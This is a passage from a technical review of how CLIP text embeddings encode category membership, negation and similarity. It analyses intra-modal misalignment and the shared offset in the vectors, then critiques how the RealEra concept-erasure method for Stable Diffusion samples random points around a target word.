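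| CLIP ViT-L | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LEAR | 0.69 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Frequency ratio | 0.28 | 0.28 | – | – |

LEAR's word vectors were trained specifically on pairs of categories and members, so its top score is expected. The frequency ratio compares how common the two words are and scores 0.28 without using their meanings. CLIP ViT-L, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, scores about a third of the way from that baseline to LEAR. OpenCLIP ViT-H, the type of encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, scores close to zero, even though it is the largest of the four. Results for one CLIP model therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

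We can infer little from these correlations about the cosine distances that erasure methods use. The exterior angle requires a third vector and its value depends on the order of the two words, and Alper and Averbuch-Elor do not report results for plain cosine on the same pairs. Their result shows that the positions of CLIP's text vectors contain some information about category membership that the distance between two words does not capture.

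A second text-only test from the same study gave more favourable results. Alper and Averbuch-Elor wrote caption hierarchies with the help of language models and checked the 1,000 test items by hand. Each hierarchy has four levels, such as "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and a full sentence about a goat eating leaves there. They ranked the captions by distance from the empty text and compared that ranking with the true order, from general to specific. For CLIP ViT-B, the average Kendall correlation was 0.89, which means that more than nine in ten pairs of captions were in the right order. Specific captions are usually longer, which could explain part of this result. After the further training, restricting the test to captions of similar length made almost no difference, but Alper and Averbuch-Elor did not repeat that check on the original CLIP.

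They also tested CLIP ViT-L on photographs that each had a broad and a narrow label, such as "stringed instrument" and "banjo". The correct pair of labels was among its five best guesses 61% of the time. This mostly tests whether text vectors match image vectors. CLIP could do well with "banjo" and "guitar" in almost any position relative to each other, as long as each was close enough to its own pictures.

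Chen used a different method to study category membership, comparing five CLIP-type models with seven text-only models. Most earlier comparisons had used GPT-2 or BERT, but Chen chose sentence transformers, which are a stronger and fairer comparison because they learn from pairs of texts by a contrastive method much like CLIP's.

The test builds a phrase out of each pair of words. "Robin, a type of bird" means the same as "robin", so their cosine should be near 1. "Robin, a type of cat" describes something that doesn't exist, so its vector should move away from "robin" and towards "cat". Swapping the words produces a different phrase, so the test can distinguish "a robin is a type of bird" from "a bird is a type of robin", even though cosine itself is symmetric.

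The sentence transformers generally did better than the CLIP-type models. But Chen argues that the CLIP-type models have an inherent advantage in distinguishing a category and its member (such as "dog" and "puppy") from two members of the same category (such as "dog" and "cat"). This distinction is the most important one for erasure. The finding is encouraging for CLIP, but Chen's measures rely on specially worded phrases, so a method that measures the distance from "dog" to "cat" directly may not benefit from it.

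Chen's review also mentions that Liao, Chen and Du trained a simple linear classifier to find a word's hypernyms, and that it did better on CLIP's text vectors than on BERT's. A trained classifier can give more weight to the dimensions that matter for category membership, while cosine similarity weights every dimension equally.

### Does text similarity show up in the pictures?

None of the tests so far involves an image generator. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, connect these tests to the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates. WordNet is a database of English words arranged by category, and its lowest levels include the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet can therefore place a generated picture in the hierarchy.

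Baryshnikov and Ryabinin took every WordNet category that contains at least one of those classes and generated 32 pictures for each, with prompts such as "An image of a dog." A classifier then estimated the probability that each picture showed one of the kinds in the category, which for "dog" means any dog breed. The average, which they call the In-Subtree Probability, was 0.33 across all categories for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A second measure, the Subtree Coverage Score, rises when the pictures show many different kinds and each one is clearly recognisable. In a separate check, differences between models on both measures correlated moderately with human preferences.

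They also calculated the average cosine between each category's text vector and the text vectors of its kinds, using the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across categories, this average correlated with the In-Subtree Probability at about 0.40. The correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.41 at four settings of guidance, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. So Stable Diffusion is more likely to draw one of a general word's specific kinds when their CLIP text vectors are close to the general word's vector.

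The relationship could be stronger than 0.40 suggests, because the measure gives high scores to very broad categories. "Entity" automatically scores 1 because any recognisable object counts as correct, although the word is presumably far from "banjo" and "green lizard" in the text space. Words with two meanings probably inflate the correlation. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found that the generators depicted only one meaning of "convertible" and "landing", and it was not the WordNet one. If CLIP's vector mainly reflects the same wrong meaning, the word will be far from its listed kinds and the pictures will also be wrong. This would raise the correlation without showing whether CLIP captures finer differences between categories.

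Rarity hardly matters here, though it looked like a possible explanation for some of the odd distances in the "dog" table. How often a category appeared in the captions of LAION-2B-en, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on, had a correlation of only 0.04 with the In-Subtree Probability. CLIP itself learned from different captions, so rarity could still affect the text vectors.

The correlation with the Subtree Coverage Score was slightly negative, between −0.14 and −0.19. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin suggest that a diverse category that the model represents inaccurately may score higher on coverage. Possibly, kinds with similar names and vectors also look alike, which leaves less variety to draw. Either way, a short distance between "dog" and its breeds does not mean that the prompt "dog" will produce many breeds. An erasure that stops the prompt "dog" from working could therefore leave intact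 the breeds that the prompt rarely produced.

### Opposites and negation

The word benchmarks include some opposites, such as "old" and "new" in SimLex-999, which raters judged very dissimilar. But Wolfe and Caliskan report only one correlation for each benchmark, so their results don't show whether CLIP keeps such pairs apart. The low scores on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 are consistent with CLIP handling opposites poorly, but also with several other problems.

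Negated phrases are harder than single opposites, because the vector has to record which word the "no" applies to. Chen's review lists Yuksekgonul and colleagues among those who report that CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model, which registers which words are present but largely ignores how they fit together. A pure bag-of-words encoder would give "a dog but no cat" and "a cat but no dog" the same vector.

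Researchers disagree about where this failure arises. According to Chen's summary, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found that CLIP's text and image encoders each connect attributes with the right objects, and they attribute the failure to the cosine similarity used to compare the two. Kamath, Hessel and Chang tested the text encoder alone by training a second model to reconstruct captions from CLIP's text vectors. The second model failed on captions with more complex structure, including negated ones. If a word like "no" cannot be recovered from the vector, replacing cosine with a better measure of distance will not fix the problem.

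The reconstruction experiment gives direct evidence about text vectors. A test in which CLIP picks the picture without a dog is less direct, because a wrong choice could come from the text vector, the image vector or the comparison between them. Similarly, even if images of one class form a compact region in CLIP's space, that would not determine where the text vectors for "hound", "cat" and "no dogs" lie in relation to "dog". It would make it possible to handle "no dogs" by looking for images outside the dog region, without relying on the encoder to understand "no".

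An embedding that ignores the word "no" would be a problem for concept erasure mainly in longer prompts. If "a street with no dogs" has nearly the same vector as "a street with dogs", a method that erases by distance will treat both as requests for a dog, and may damage pictures that would never have contained a dog.

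## Why can training on image-caption pairs distort distances between texts?

CLIP's contrastive loss never compares two texts, so distances between text vectors are a by-product of matching captions to images. This matching often brings related texts together, which is why "pooch" ends up near "dog". But it doesn't fully determine the text vectors, and they all share a large common component that carries little information about any one text's meaning.

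### Same scores, different distances

An invented example shows the freedom in where captions can go. A photo of a dog is at (1, 0, 0), a photo of a cat is at (0, 1, 0), and three captions are in one of two arrangements, with every vector having length 1.

| Caption | Arrangement A | Arrangement B | Score with dog photo | Score with cat photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
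| "hound" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| "cat" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |

Arrangement B differs from arrangement A only in the sign of the third coordinate of "hound". Both photos have a zero in that coordinate, so flipping the sign leaves every image-text score unchanged, and therefore the loss too. But the cosine between "dog" and "hound" falls from 1 to 0.28, while the cosine between "dog" and "cat" stays at 0.36. In arrangement B, "cat" is therefore closer to "dog" than "hound" is, as in Xue and colleagues' table. Since both arrangements have the same loss, minimizing it does not favor arrangement A.

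Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, call this problem intra-modal misalignment: similarities within one modality (texts with texts, or images with images) can be wrong even when images and texts match each other well. They consider two captions that each lie at a cosine distance $r$ from the same image, where cosine distance means 1 minus the cosine. The captions, they write, can be anywhere from 0 to $2r$ apart. The upper limit should be higher. If each caption makes an angle $\theta$ with the image, captions on opposite sides of it are $2\theta$ apart, and their cosine distance is

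$$1-\cos 2\theta = 2-2\cos^2\theta = 2r(2-r)\qquad (r\le 1)$$

In arrangement B, $r$ is 0.2 and the distance between "dog" and "hound" is 0.72, well above 0.4.

By the same formula, two captions of one image would have to be close together if $r$ were small. At $r = 0.01$, they could be at most 0.04 apart. In CLIP, $r$ is much larger because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. For CLIP ViT-L/14, Mistretta and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image vector and the average text vector. That alone implies that matching images and captions have an average cosine of at most 0.66. At 0.66, two captions of one image could still have a cosine with each other as low as −0.12.

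This is a worst case for a single image, but real training compares each caption with many images. Exact scores against 768 images whose vectors point in independent directions would determine a 768-number text vector. Training constrains text vectors only weakly in directions the image vectors hardly use, and how much this distorts distances between texts has to be measured.

### How large is the misalignment?

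Mistretta and colleagues measured this distortion for texts using three collections of photographs, with several captions per photograph. They took one caption as a query and ranked all the other captions by cosine similarity to it, without using the photographs. A good ranking puts the other captions of the same photograph at the top.

They then repeated the search with an image-like query. They fed between one and four made-up image patches into CLIP's image encoder and, keeping the encoders frozen, adjusted the patches for 1,000 steps to bring the output close to the query's text vector. The resulting vector cannot hold more information about the caption than the text vector it was fitted to, but comparing it with other captions is now an image-text comparison, which CLIP was trained for. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct caption ranks above all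 the incorrect ones. SigLIP is a CLIP-like model with a different image-text loss.

| Model | Text query | Image-like query |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.2 | 41.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.8 | 44.4 |

The gain is consistent but modest. It was larger on nine collections of text unrelated to photographs, such as scientific abstracts and newsgroup posts, where CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 27.0 to 34.0 on average. Gains on these collections ranged from 0.1 points on film reviews to 13.9 on newsgroup posts.

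The method needed tuning. On the tuning data, ViT-L/14 scored 52.6 with plain text but only 51.7 with one patch, and it needed four patches to reach 56.0. In a simpler test, Mistretta and colleagues trained one linear layer to turn text vectors into image-like ones, which also raised the ViT-B/32 score, from 37.7 to 39.3. So even a fixed linear transformation of the query vector recovers part of what plain cosine similarity misses.

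Mistretta and colleagues also tested the conversion on image classification, where it should lower accuracy. CLIP normally classifies a photo by comparing it with prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Converting the prompts into image-like vectors turned this into an image-image comparison, and the accuracy of ViT-L/14 fell from 72.2% to 50.1%. They attribute the fall to intra-modal misalignment, but information lost in the conversion could also explain it. If so, the gains in caption retrieval are more impressive, because they came despite that loss.

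In one of their experiments, they removed photos from a large set until the prompts for "dog" and "cat" classified every remaining photo correctly. Then they used each dog photo to search for other dogs. On average, 26.8% of the results that should have been dogs were cats. Distances between images were therefore unreliable even when every image matched the right text, and nothing in the loss suggests that distances between texts would be different.

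Adding the missing comparison between images seems to help. SLIP, a variant of CLIP, has an extra loss term that pulls together two altered copies of the same image, and for SLIP the image-to-image version of the conversion brought almost no gain (from 35.1 to 35.3 for the smaller model). The gain for texts on the tuning captions was also small, at 0.6 and 0.2 points for the two SLIP models, even though the extra term doesn't involve texts. But a small gain doesn't mean the distances are good. Without the conversion, SLIP's text scores on those captions were 45.8 and 49.8, below the 51.4 of CLIP ViT-B/32.

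*IsoCLIP* (2026) traces part of the problem to the projection matrices at the end of the two encoders. Write $x$ for the image encoder's output before projection, $y$ and $y'$ for the outputs for two texts, and $P_I$ and $P_T$ for the matrices. Before normalisation, the two kinds of comparison are

$$\text{image with text: } x^{\top}(P_I^{\top}P_T)\,y \qquad\qquad \text{text with text: } y^{\top}(P_T^{\top}P_T)\,y'$$

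Training shapes the image-text operator $P_I^{\top}P_T$ directly, because every score contains it. The within-modality operator $P_T^{\top}P_T$ enters the loss only through the length of each text vector, which CLIP divides by to normalise the vector. *IsoCLIP* describes the image-text operator as aligning the modalities, and the within-modality operator as enforcing normalisation without promoting alignment.

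The proposed repair discards the directions that the image-text operator stretches most and least, and keeps a middle band where the stretch is fairly even. The cut-offs were chosen using Caltech101 photographs and COCO captions, then kept the same for all other datasets. The repaired projections outperformed existing methods on image retrieval and text retrieval, but they made text-to-image retrieval worse. So some of the directions that help CLIP match captions to pictures make its comparisons between captions worse.

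Since Stable Diffusion 1.4 skips the text projection, any distortion that arises there affects pooled distances but not the conditioning sequence.

### An offset that all texts share

The cosines in the "dog" table were all above 0.7, even for the dhole, probably because CLIP's text vectors are not centred on the origin. Levi and Gilboa studied the vectors of CLIP ViT-B/32 for COCO images and captions before normalisation. The caption vectors lie on a thin shell, at a nearly constant distance from their average. The shell is an ellipsoid because the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. The image vectors lie on a separate ellipsoid, and both ellipsoids are well away from the origin. Levi and Gilboa found the same general shape in ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

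The average text vector has a length of about 5.75, and the captions lie about 5.59 from it. Each text vector is thus the sum of a shared offset and an individual part of roughly equal length. If the individual parts are at right angles to the offset, and $\rho$ is the cosine between two of them, the cosine between the full vectors is

$$\cos = \frac{5.75^2+5.59^2\rho}{5.75^2+5.59^2}\approx 0.51+0.49\rho$$

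| Cosine after subtracting the average | Cosine before |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Two unrelated captions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.51, so raw similarities should be compared with that baseline rather than zero. Wolfe and Caliskan found an average of 0.25 for unrelated sentences, but they measured vectors before the projection. The projection may therefore move text vectors even closer together, although the two studies used different sentences. Single nouns may have a different baseline.

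In this simple version, subtracting the average spreads the scores out but doesn't change their order, because the full cosine rises whenever $\rho$ does. So the offset can explain why "cat" scores as high as 0.91 with "dog", but it can't by itself explain why "cat" scores higher with "dog" than "service dog" does.

The contrastive loss does little to prevent all caption embeddings from sharing an offset. If we add $c$ times a unit vector $w$, orthogonal to every image and caption embedding, to every caption embedding and rescale the results to length 1, every image-text score shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Dividing the temperature by the same factor restores the original loss exactly. But the cosine between two texts changes from $s$ to $(s+c^2)/(1+c^2)$. With $c=1$, the cosine between unrelated texts rises from 0 to 0.5.

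Levi and Gilboa think the offset is useful. They moved the image shell towards and away from the origin and recalculated the loss on about 5,000 COCO pairs. The loss was lowest near the shell's trained position, and moving the text shell gave a similar result. This may partly reflect the temperature, which was set during training with the offsets in place, and they don't describe retuning it at each position.

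Subtracting the average also doesn't change the ellipsoid's shape, so the directions with the largest variance still dominate every cosine, whether or not they carry the distinctions that matter. Whitening goes further and rescales all directions to equal variance. Levi and Gilboa whitened the vectors to study the shell, but they didn't check whether the new neighbours made more sense. Whitening magnifies the directions in which the vectors hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. *IsoCLIP* cuts directions from both ends of its spectrum, which suggests a similar caution, although it ranks directions by how strongly they link images with texts, not by variance.

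### Common concepts near the average

Levi and Gilboa's explanation for the offset starts with a flaw in the training signal. A large batch is bound to contain captions that also fit other images, and the loss counts those matches as errors. When a network can't tell which of several fitting captions is the labeled one, hedging gives it a lower average loss. Suppose two photos of dogs on grass fit each other's captions equally well. A network that gives each caption a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per photo. A network that gives one caption 0.9 picks the right one only half the time, so its loss is 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, or 1.20 on average.

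CLIP's embeddings lie on a shell that is not centred on the origin, so a vector close to their average has a fairly high cosine similarity with all of them. This makes it easy to hedge when a text could match many images. Levi and Gilboa therefore predict that common themes lie closer to the average vector than distinctive ones.

Levi and Gilboa test this prediction with conformity, their term for a text's average cosine with all the other texts. Conformity correlates at 0.9998 with the text's cosine to the average vector. This correlation is almost guaranteed, because averaging the cosines with many vectors amounts to taking the cosine with their average, as Levi and Gilboa prove for a thin shell. The result makes conformity quick to compute, but it doesn't establish that concepts with many training captions have high conformity, because they did not count training captions. Their examples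 fit the idea, with common scenes scoring high and exotic captions low. All the captions they show have eight words, so length can't explain the differences among those scores.

If the prediction holds for single words, the order of a word's neighbours could change, and subtracting the average would not necessarily restore it. For example, suppose the average vector is (1, 0, 0) and the shell's radius is 1. "Dog" and "cat" are common and lean towards the average, with individual parts (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), while "hound" is rarer and leans away, with (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

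| Pair | Raw cosine | Average subtracted | First coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "cat" | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| "dog" and "hound" | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

In this exaggerated case, "dog" and "hound" differ only in how common they are, yet "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "hound" until we remove the first coordinate. Subtracting the average removes only what all words share equally, so the differences due to frequency remain. Removing the whole frequency direction would eliminate them, but would also discard any meaning that lay along it.

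This could explain why "dhole" and "jackal" score below "goat" in the "dog" table. But Levi and Gilboa's data are captions, so confirming it would require testing single nouns with known training counts.

### The argument that no ideal CLIP exists

More data or a better loss might reduce these distortions, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) argues that no training could fix some of CLIP's failures, because no arrangement of unit vectors compared by cosine could avoid them.

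They set up a simplified world with at most as many object concepts as the space has dimensions. Each concept has one picture and one text, and no concept is a kind of another. An ideal space must meet four conditions:

- Basic content: a picture of a car is closer to "car" than to "ball", a picture of both is closer to "car" than to any third thing, and changing an object's colour moves its picture less than changing the object.
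- Attribute binding: a red car with a black ball gets a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
- Spatial relations: pictures with the objects in different places get different vectors, and pictures that share a location or relation are closer than those that don't.
- Negation: "chair" and "not a chair" are farther apart than other pairs, while "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer than "chair" and "penguin", since most pictures fit both negations.

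The proofs show that no space can satisfy basic content together with any one of the other conditions. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that no space can satisfy any two of the conditions at once. For example, the proofs don't rule out a space that satisfies both binding and negation.

Kang and colleagues start with a picture of two objects and place its vector where its similarity to both objects, minus its similarity to all other objects, is greatest. If the vectors of all the concepts add up to roughly zero, this vector is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. Trained CLIP doesn't meet that assumption, given the offset that Levi and Gilboa measured, but the proof is about an ideal space.

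For binding, they model the vector for "a red car" as the car vector, slightly shrunk, plus a small amount of "red". If each colour suits both objects equally well, that amount is the same for both objects. "A red car and a black ball" then has the same vector as "a black car and a red ball", because both are the sum of the same car, ball, red and black parts.

The spatial argument uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first picture has the objects in the same location as the second, and in the same relation to each other as the third, so it should be close to both. But when Kang and colleagues calculate the best position for each picture given three captions, the spatial components of the second and third are exactly opposite, so moving the first towards one moves it away from the other.

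The best place for "not a chair" is as far as possible from pictures of chairs and close to everything else, which is the opposite of the "chair" vector. If every negated phrase is placed this way, "not a chair" and "not a penguin" have the same cosine similarity as "chair" and "penguin", although the negated phrases should be closer to each other.

Each argument replaces inequalities with a stronger condition, the optimum of a sum. Many arrangements can satisfy the inequalities without reaching that optimum. For example, five concepts can be spread evenly so that every pair has a cosine of −0.25. If $w$ is a direction at right angles to all of them, each negated text can be placed at $(-t(x)+w)/\sqrt{2}$, where $t(x)$ is the plain text's vector. The cosine is then 0.375 between "not a chair" and "not a penguin", −0.71 between "chair" and "not a chair", and 0.18 between "penguin" and "not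 a chair". The offset shared by the negated texts is enough to satisfy all the negation inequalities without moving the plain concepts.

An extra coordinate also separates the colour pairings. If the two scenes are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.2), where the first four numbers stand for car, ball, red and black, their cosine is 0.97 instead of 1. When Kang and colleagues tested random noise, the pairings still nearly coincided, but a trained network could use the extra coordinate systematically. Their result is better read as describing vectors that simply add up their contents than as proving that no cosine-based space can separate the pairings.

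That description fits CLIP's behaviour fairly well. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 20.2% on a test of attribute binding, 30.5% on one of spatial relations and 41.5% on one of negation, where guessing gives 25% on each. Kang and colleagues then left the encoders unchanged but compared every token vector with every image patch, and trained a small network on the resulting grid. With COCO training data, the three scores rose to 39.9%, 63.7% and 48.6%.

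Some of the spatial gain came from outside the encoders, since the grid preserves patch positions and fixed codes replace words like "above". Without those codes, a version trained on synthetic images still scored 48.6% on the spatial test. So a network can recover distinctions that are lost when pooled embeddings are compared by a single cosine similarity, as Li and colleagues also found with LLaVA.

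Similarity would also depend on length if a text's vector added up the text's contents. If the vector is the rescaled sum of $k$ unrelated parts, its cosine with each part is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for nine. "A dog asleep on a sofa by the window" would then be far from "dog", although it describes one. Kang and colleagues found that the more objects a COCO image contained, the lower its similarity to each object's name, and that beyond six to eight objects the similarity was no higher than that of random noise. They did not run the same test on pairs of texts. The drop from "cat" to "domestic cat" in the "dog" table would fit this pattern, but it is only one phrase.

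None of this determines whether "dog" should be closer to "service dog" than to "cat". The simplified world excludes kinds of dog, and Kang and colleagues state that their conditions do not require synonyms or hierarchies to be placed correctly. In the evenly spread arrangement they use for negation, every pair of concepts has the same cosine similarity, so "dog" is as far from "cat" as from "teapot". A space could therefore meet their standard for basic content and still be useless for finding words with related meanings.

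The closest result is a lemma about prepositions. "Beside" covers both "left of" and "right of", so its best position is between them, where the difference between left and right cancels out. This puts "beside" closer than "left of" to pictures of one thing above another, although both captions are equally wrong for those pictures. A general noun like "dog" might similarly sit among the names of its kinds and end up too close to things outside the category. The lemma doesn't show this, though, because it depends on left and right being opposites, and dog breeds aren't opposites.

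## What goes wrong when a method erases everything within a fixed distance?

A sphere around "dog" contains a handful of words and is otherwise empty, so points picked from it at random almost never land near "puppy" or "pooch". RealEra, the method that Xue and colleagues single out for criticism, never looks up which words lie inside its sphere. A method that did look them up and erased them all would still erase too much, because the sphere needed to include every listed kind of dog also included "cat" and "pig".

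### How RealEra works

In *RealEra*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) address what they call concept residue, where prompts that don't name an erased concept still produce it. After an earlier method, MACE, had erased "airplane", the prompt "Antonov An-225 Mriya stunning take off from the airport" still produced a plane. Similarly, "A still of Mission Impossible" could bring back Tom Cruise's face. Liu, An and colleagues assume that such expressions lie near the target in the embedding space, so they try to erase the whole region around it.

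Call the target's vector $e$. RealEra draws a vector $v$ with the same number of dimensions from a standard normal distribution, and a radius $r$ evenly between 0 and a limit $D_1$. The perturbation is

$$\eta = r\,\frac{v-e}{\|v-e\|}$$

so $e+\eta$ lies at distance $r$ from the target. RealEra keeps the point only if its cosine with $e$ falls between a lower and an upper threshold, which rules out points that have turned too far from the target and points that have hardly turned at all. Both checks compare the point with the target, and neither compares it with the vector of any real word.

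RealEra adds $\eta$ to the vectors of the target's token and the tokens after it. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so only these vectors can contain information about the target.

The method erases the accepted points along with the target by training the edited model to respond to them as the original model responded to the anchor. Liu and colleagues found that mapping many points to a single anchor could damage the model's images, so they also shift the anchor in the same direction as the point, but by a radius $r'$ with a smaller limit $D_1'$.

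To protect everything else, the method uses a second set of random points. These points lie between $D_1$ and a larger distance $D_2$ from the target, with a cosine below the lower threshold, and the edited model should respond to them exactly as before. In the published algorithm, the list of preserved vectors starts empty, so it contains only random points and no named concepts.

RealEra then edits the model in two stages. It first solves for new key and value matrices with a closed-form calculation like UCE's, weighting each preserved point a tenth as much as each erased one. It then trains LoRA modules (small matrices added to the existing weights) for 200 epochs, alternating between the plain target and freshly perturbed versions of it.

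Liu and colleagues define the neighbourhood loosely. Besides the name of the aircraft, they list "airport" as a concept near "airplane" that can bring planes back, but someone who wants to remove planes may still want pictures of an airport terminal. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the neighbourhood for the opposite purpose, defining it as tokens similar to the target that the edit must leave alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of an associated concept.

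### Why random points miss real words

Let $u$ be the direction from "dog" to "puppy", and let $n$ be a completely random direction, both written as vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $n$ add up to 1, and a random direction favours no coordinate, so each square averages $1/d$. If we turn the axes so that one of them runs along $u$, the cosine between $n$ and $u$ is simply one of those coordinates. Therefore

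$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n\cdot u)^2\big]=\frac{1}{d},\qquad |n\cdot u|\;\text{is typically about}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\approx 0.036$$

A cosine of 0.036 is an angle of about 88 degrees. About three in a thousand random directions have a cosine above 0.1 with the direction to "puppy", and fewer than one in fifty million have a cosine above 0.2.

Suppose "puppy" is at distance $\delta$ from "dog". A sample at radius $r$ is then at distance

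$$\sqrt{\delta^2+r^2-2r\delta\,(n\cdot u)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\delta^2+r^2}$$

from "puppy", which is further away than "dog" itself. If the radius equals $\delta$, the sample is about 1.4 times as far from "puppy" as "dog" is. Stopping at the best possible radius doesn't help much, because with a cosine of 0.036 the path never gets even 0.1% closer to "puppy" than its starting point.

A larger vocabulary improves the odds only slightly. With 50,000 words in independent directions around the target, the best-aligned word would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with the sample's direction. The sample could then get a little over 1% closer to that word, which is as likely to be "teapot" as "puppy".

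CLIP's vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so real words don't lie in independent directions. This makes a random sample even less likely to look like a word. If the differences between words took up only 50 of the 768 dimensions, a random shift of length 1 would have a component of about 0.26 within those dimensions and 0.97 outside them, where there are no words.

Adding random noise to the vectors of retained concepts is an easy way to lengthen the list of things to protect, but *SPEED* (2025), which describes another erasure method, reports that this creates "meaningless embeddings" that fail to produce coherent images. *SPEED* instead restricts the noise to directions in which the model's weight matrix varies least, so that the shifted vector stays close to the original after the matrix maps it. This makes the samples more coherent by keeping them near the starting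 concept, but it doesn't direct them towards synonyms. *SPEED* uses these samples only to protect concepts.

### The pull towards the origin

RealEra's directions are not completely random. The formula subtracts $e$ from the random draw, so every perturbation points partly from the target back towards the origin. A standard normal draw in 768 dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$ and is nearly at right angles to $e$. If $e$ has length $L$, the cosine between the perturbation and the direction to the origin is therefore about

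$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+768}}$$

For vectors of length 1, this cosine is 0.036, no more than chance. But the token vectors that Stable Diffusion receives are not scaled to length 1. The last layer of CLIP's text encoder standardises each vector to a length of 27.7, then adjusts it with learned scale factors. At a length of 27.7, the cosine is 0.71, and half of the squared length of every shift comes from movement straight towards the origin.

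This part of the shift moves the sample slightly closer to other words, but mostly to the wrong ones. The table assumes the other word's vector has a length of 27.7, the same as the target's.

| Other word's cosine with the target | Average cosine between the shift and the direction to that word | Closest the sample gets, as a share of the original distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 94% |
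| 0 | 0.50 | 87% |

Unrelated words benefit most, because moving from the surface of a ball towards its centre shortens the distance to points on the far side more than to points nearby.

The move towards the origin doesn't affect cosine, because it changes only a vector's length. Only the random part of the shift does. If the sample has a cosine of $\kappa$ with the target and a word has a cosine of $c$ with the target, the cosine between the sample and that word averages $\kappa c$. "Puppy" and "cat" both had a cosine of 0.912 with "dog", so a sample with $\kappa = 0.8$ would have a cosine of about 0.73 with each of them, give or take 0.01.

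All words lose similarity by the same factor, so apart from this small random variation, their order of similarity to the sample is the same as their order of similarity to "dog". If "cat" is as close to "dog" as "puppy" is, the samples will on average be equally close to both. Random sampling therefore can't correct a misplaced neighbour or find one that a search from the target's own vector would miss.

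### What erasing random points does to the model

The random points still change the model, and for the closed-form stage a short calculation gives the effect. Consider only directions at right angles to the target, among which the perturbations have no favourites. Ignore the cosine thresholds, and suppose that $r$ and $r'$ are drawn independently. Averaged over many samples, the erased points add to the objective a penalty proportional to

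$$\|W-\rho W_0\|^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,r']}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}=\frac{3D_1'}{4D_1}$$

where $W_0$ is the original key or value matrix and $W$ the edited one. Because $D_1'$ is smaller than $D_1$, $\rho$ is always below 0.75. The penalty is smallest when the matrix responds to everything at right angles to the target with less than three-quarters of its original strength. If RealEra did not shift the anchor too, $\rho$ would be 0 and the penalty would push that response towards nothing, which may be why mapping every point to a single anchor proved so damaging.

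The preserved points add a penalty proportional to $\|W-W_0\|^2$, which pulls the matrix back towards the original. Suppose there are equal numbers of the two kinds of point, $D_1'$ is half of $D_1$, and $D_2$ is twice $D_1$. The matrix would keep about 38% of its original response without the preserved points and about 63% with them. Both penalties are the same in every direction, so neither depends on where particular words lie.

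This is enough to weaken synonyms without finding any. The edit moves the part of a synonym's vector that overlaps with the target towards the anchor, and the noise shrinks the rest. The same happens to "cat" when the target is "dog", and to a lesser degree to every other word. A matrix also can't treat vectors inside a sphere differently from those outside it, so the edit can only be a compromise between the erased and the preserved points.

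The calculation has limits. With few samples, the shrinkage affects only the sampled directions. The LoRA stage also trains a nonlinear network, which could in principle learn a boundary at $D_1$.

### Does the "automobile" test show that RealEra finds neighbours?

Liu and colleagues tested each part of their method by erasing "automobile", one of the ten object classes in the CIFAR-10 image collection. They generated pictures from prompts naming the erased class, its synonyms and the nine other classes, then used CLIP to classify the pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP assigned to the class in the prompt. Each row adds one part of the method to those used in the row above.

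| Version | "Automobile" | Synonyms | Nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.75 | 92.65 | 98.95 |
| Closed-form edit | 3.42 | 22.68 | 98.85 |
| With LoRA training | 3.41 | 22.20 | 98.87 |
| With neighbour sampling | 1.90 | 3.18 | 88.21 |
| With preserved points | 1.93 | 4.82 | 97.54 |

Neighbour sampling cuts the rate for synonyms from 22.20% to 3.18%, but it also raises the failure rate on the other classes from 1.13% to 11.79%. The preserved points reverse most of that increase, but they raise the rate for synonyms slightly.

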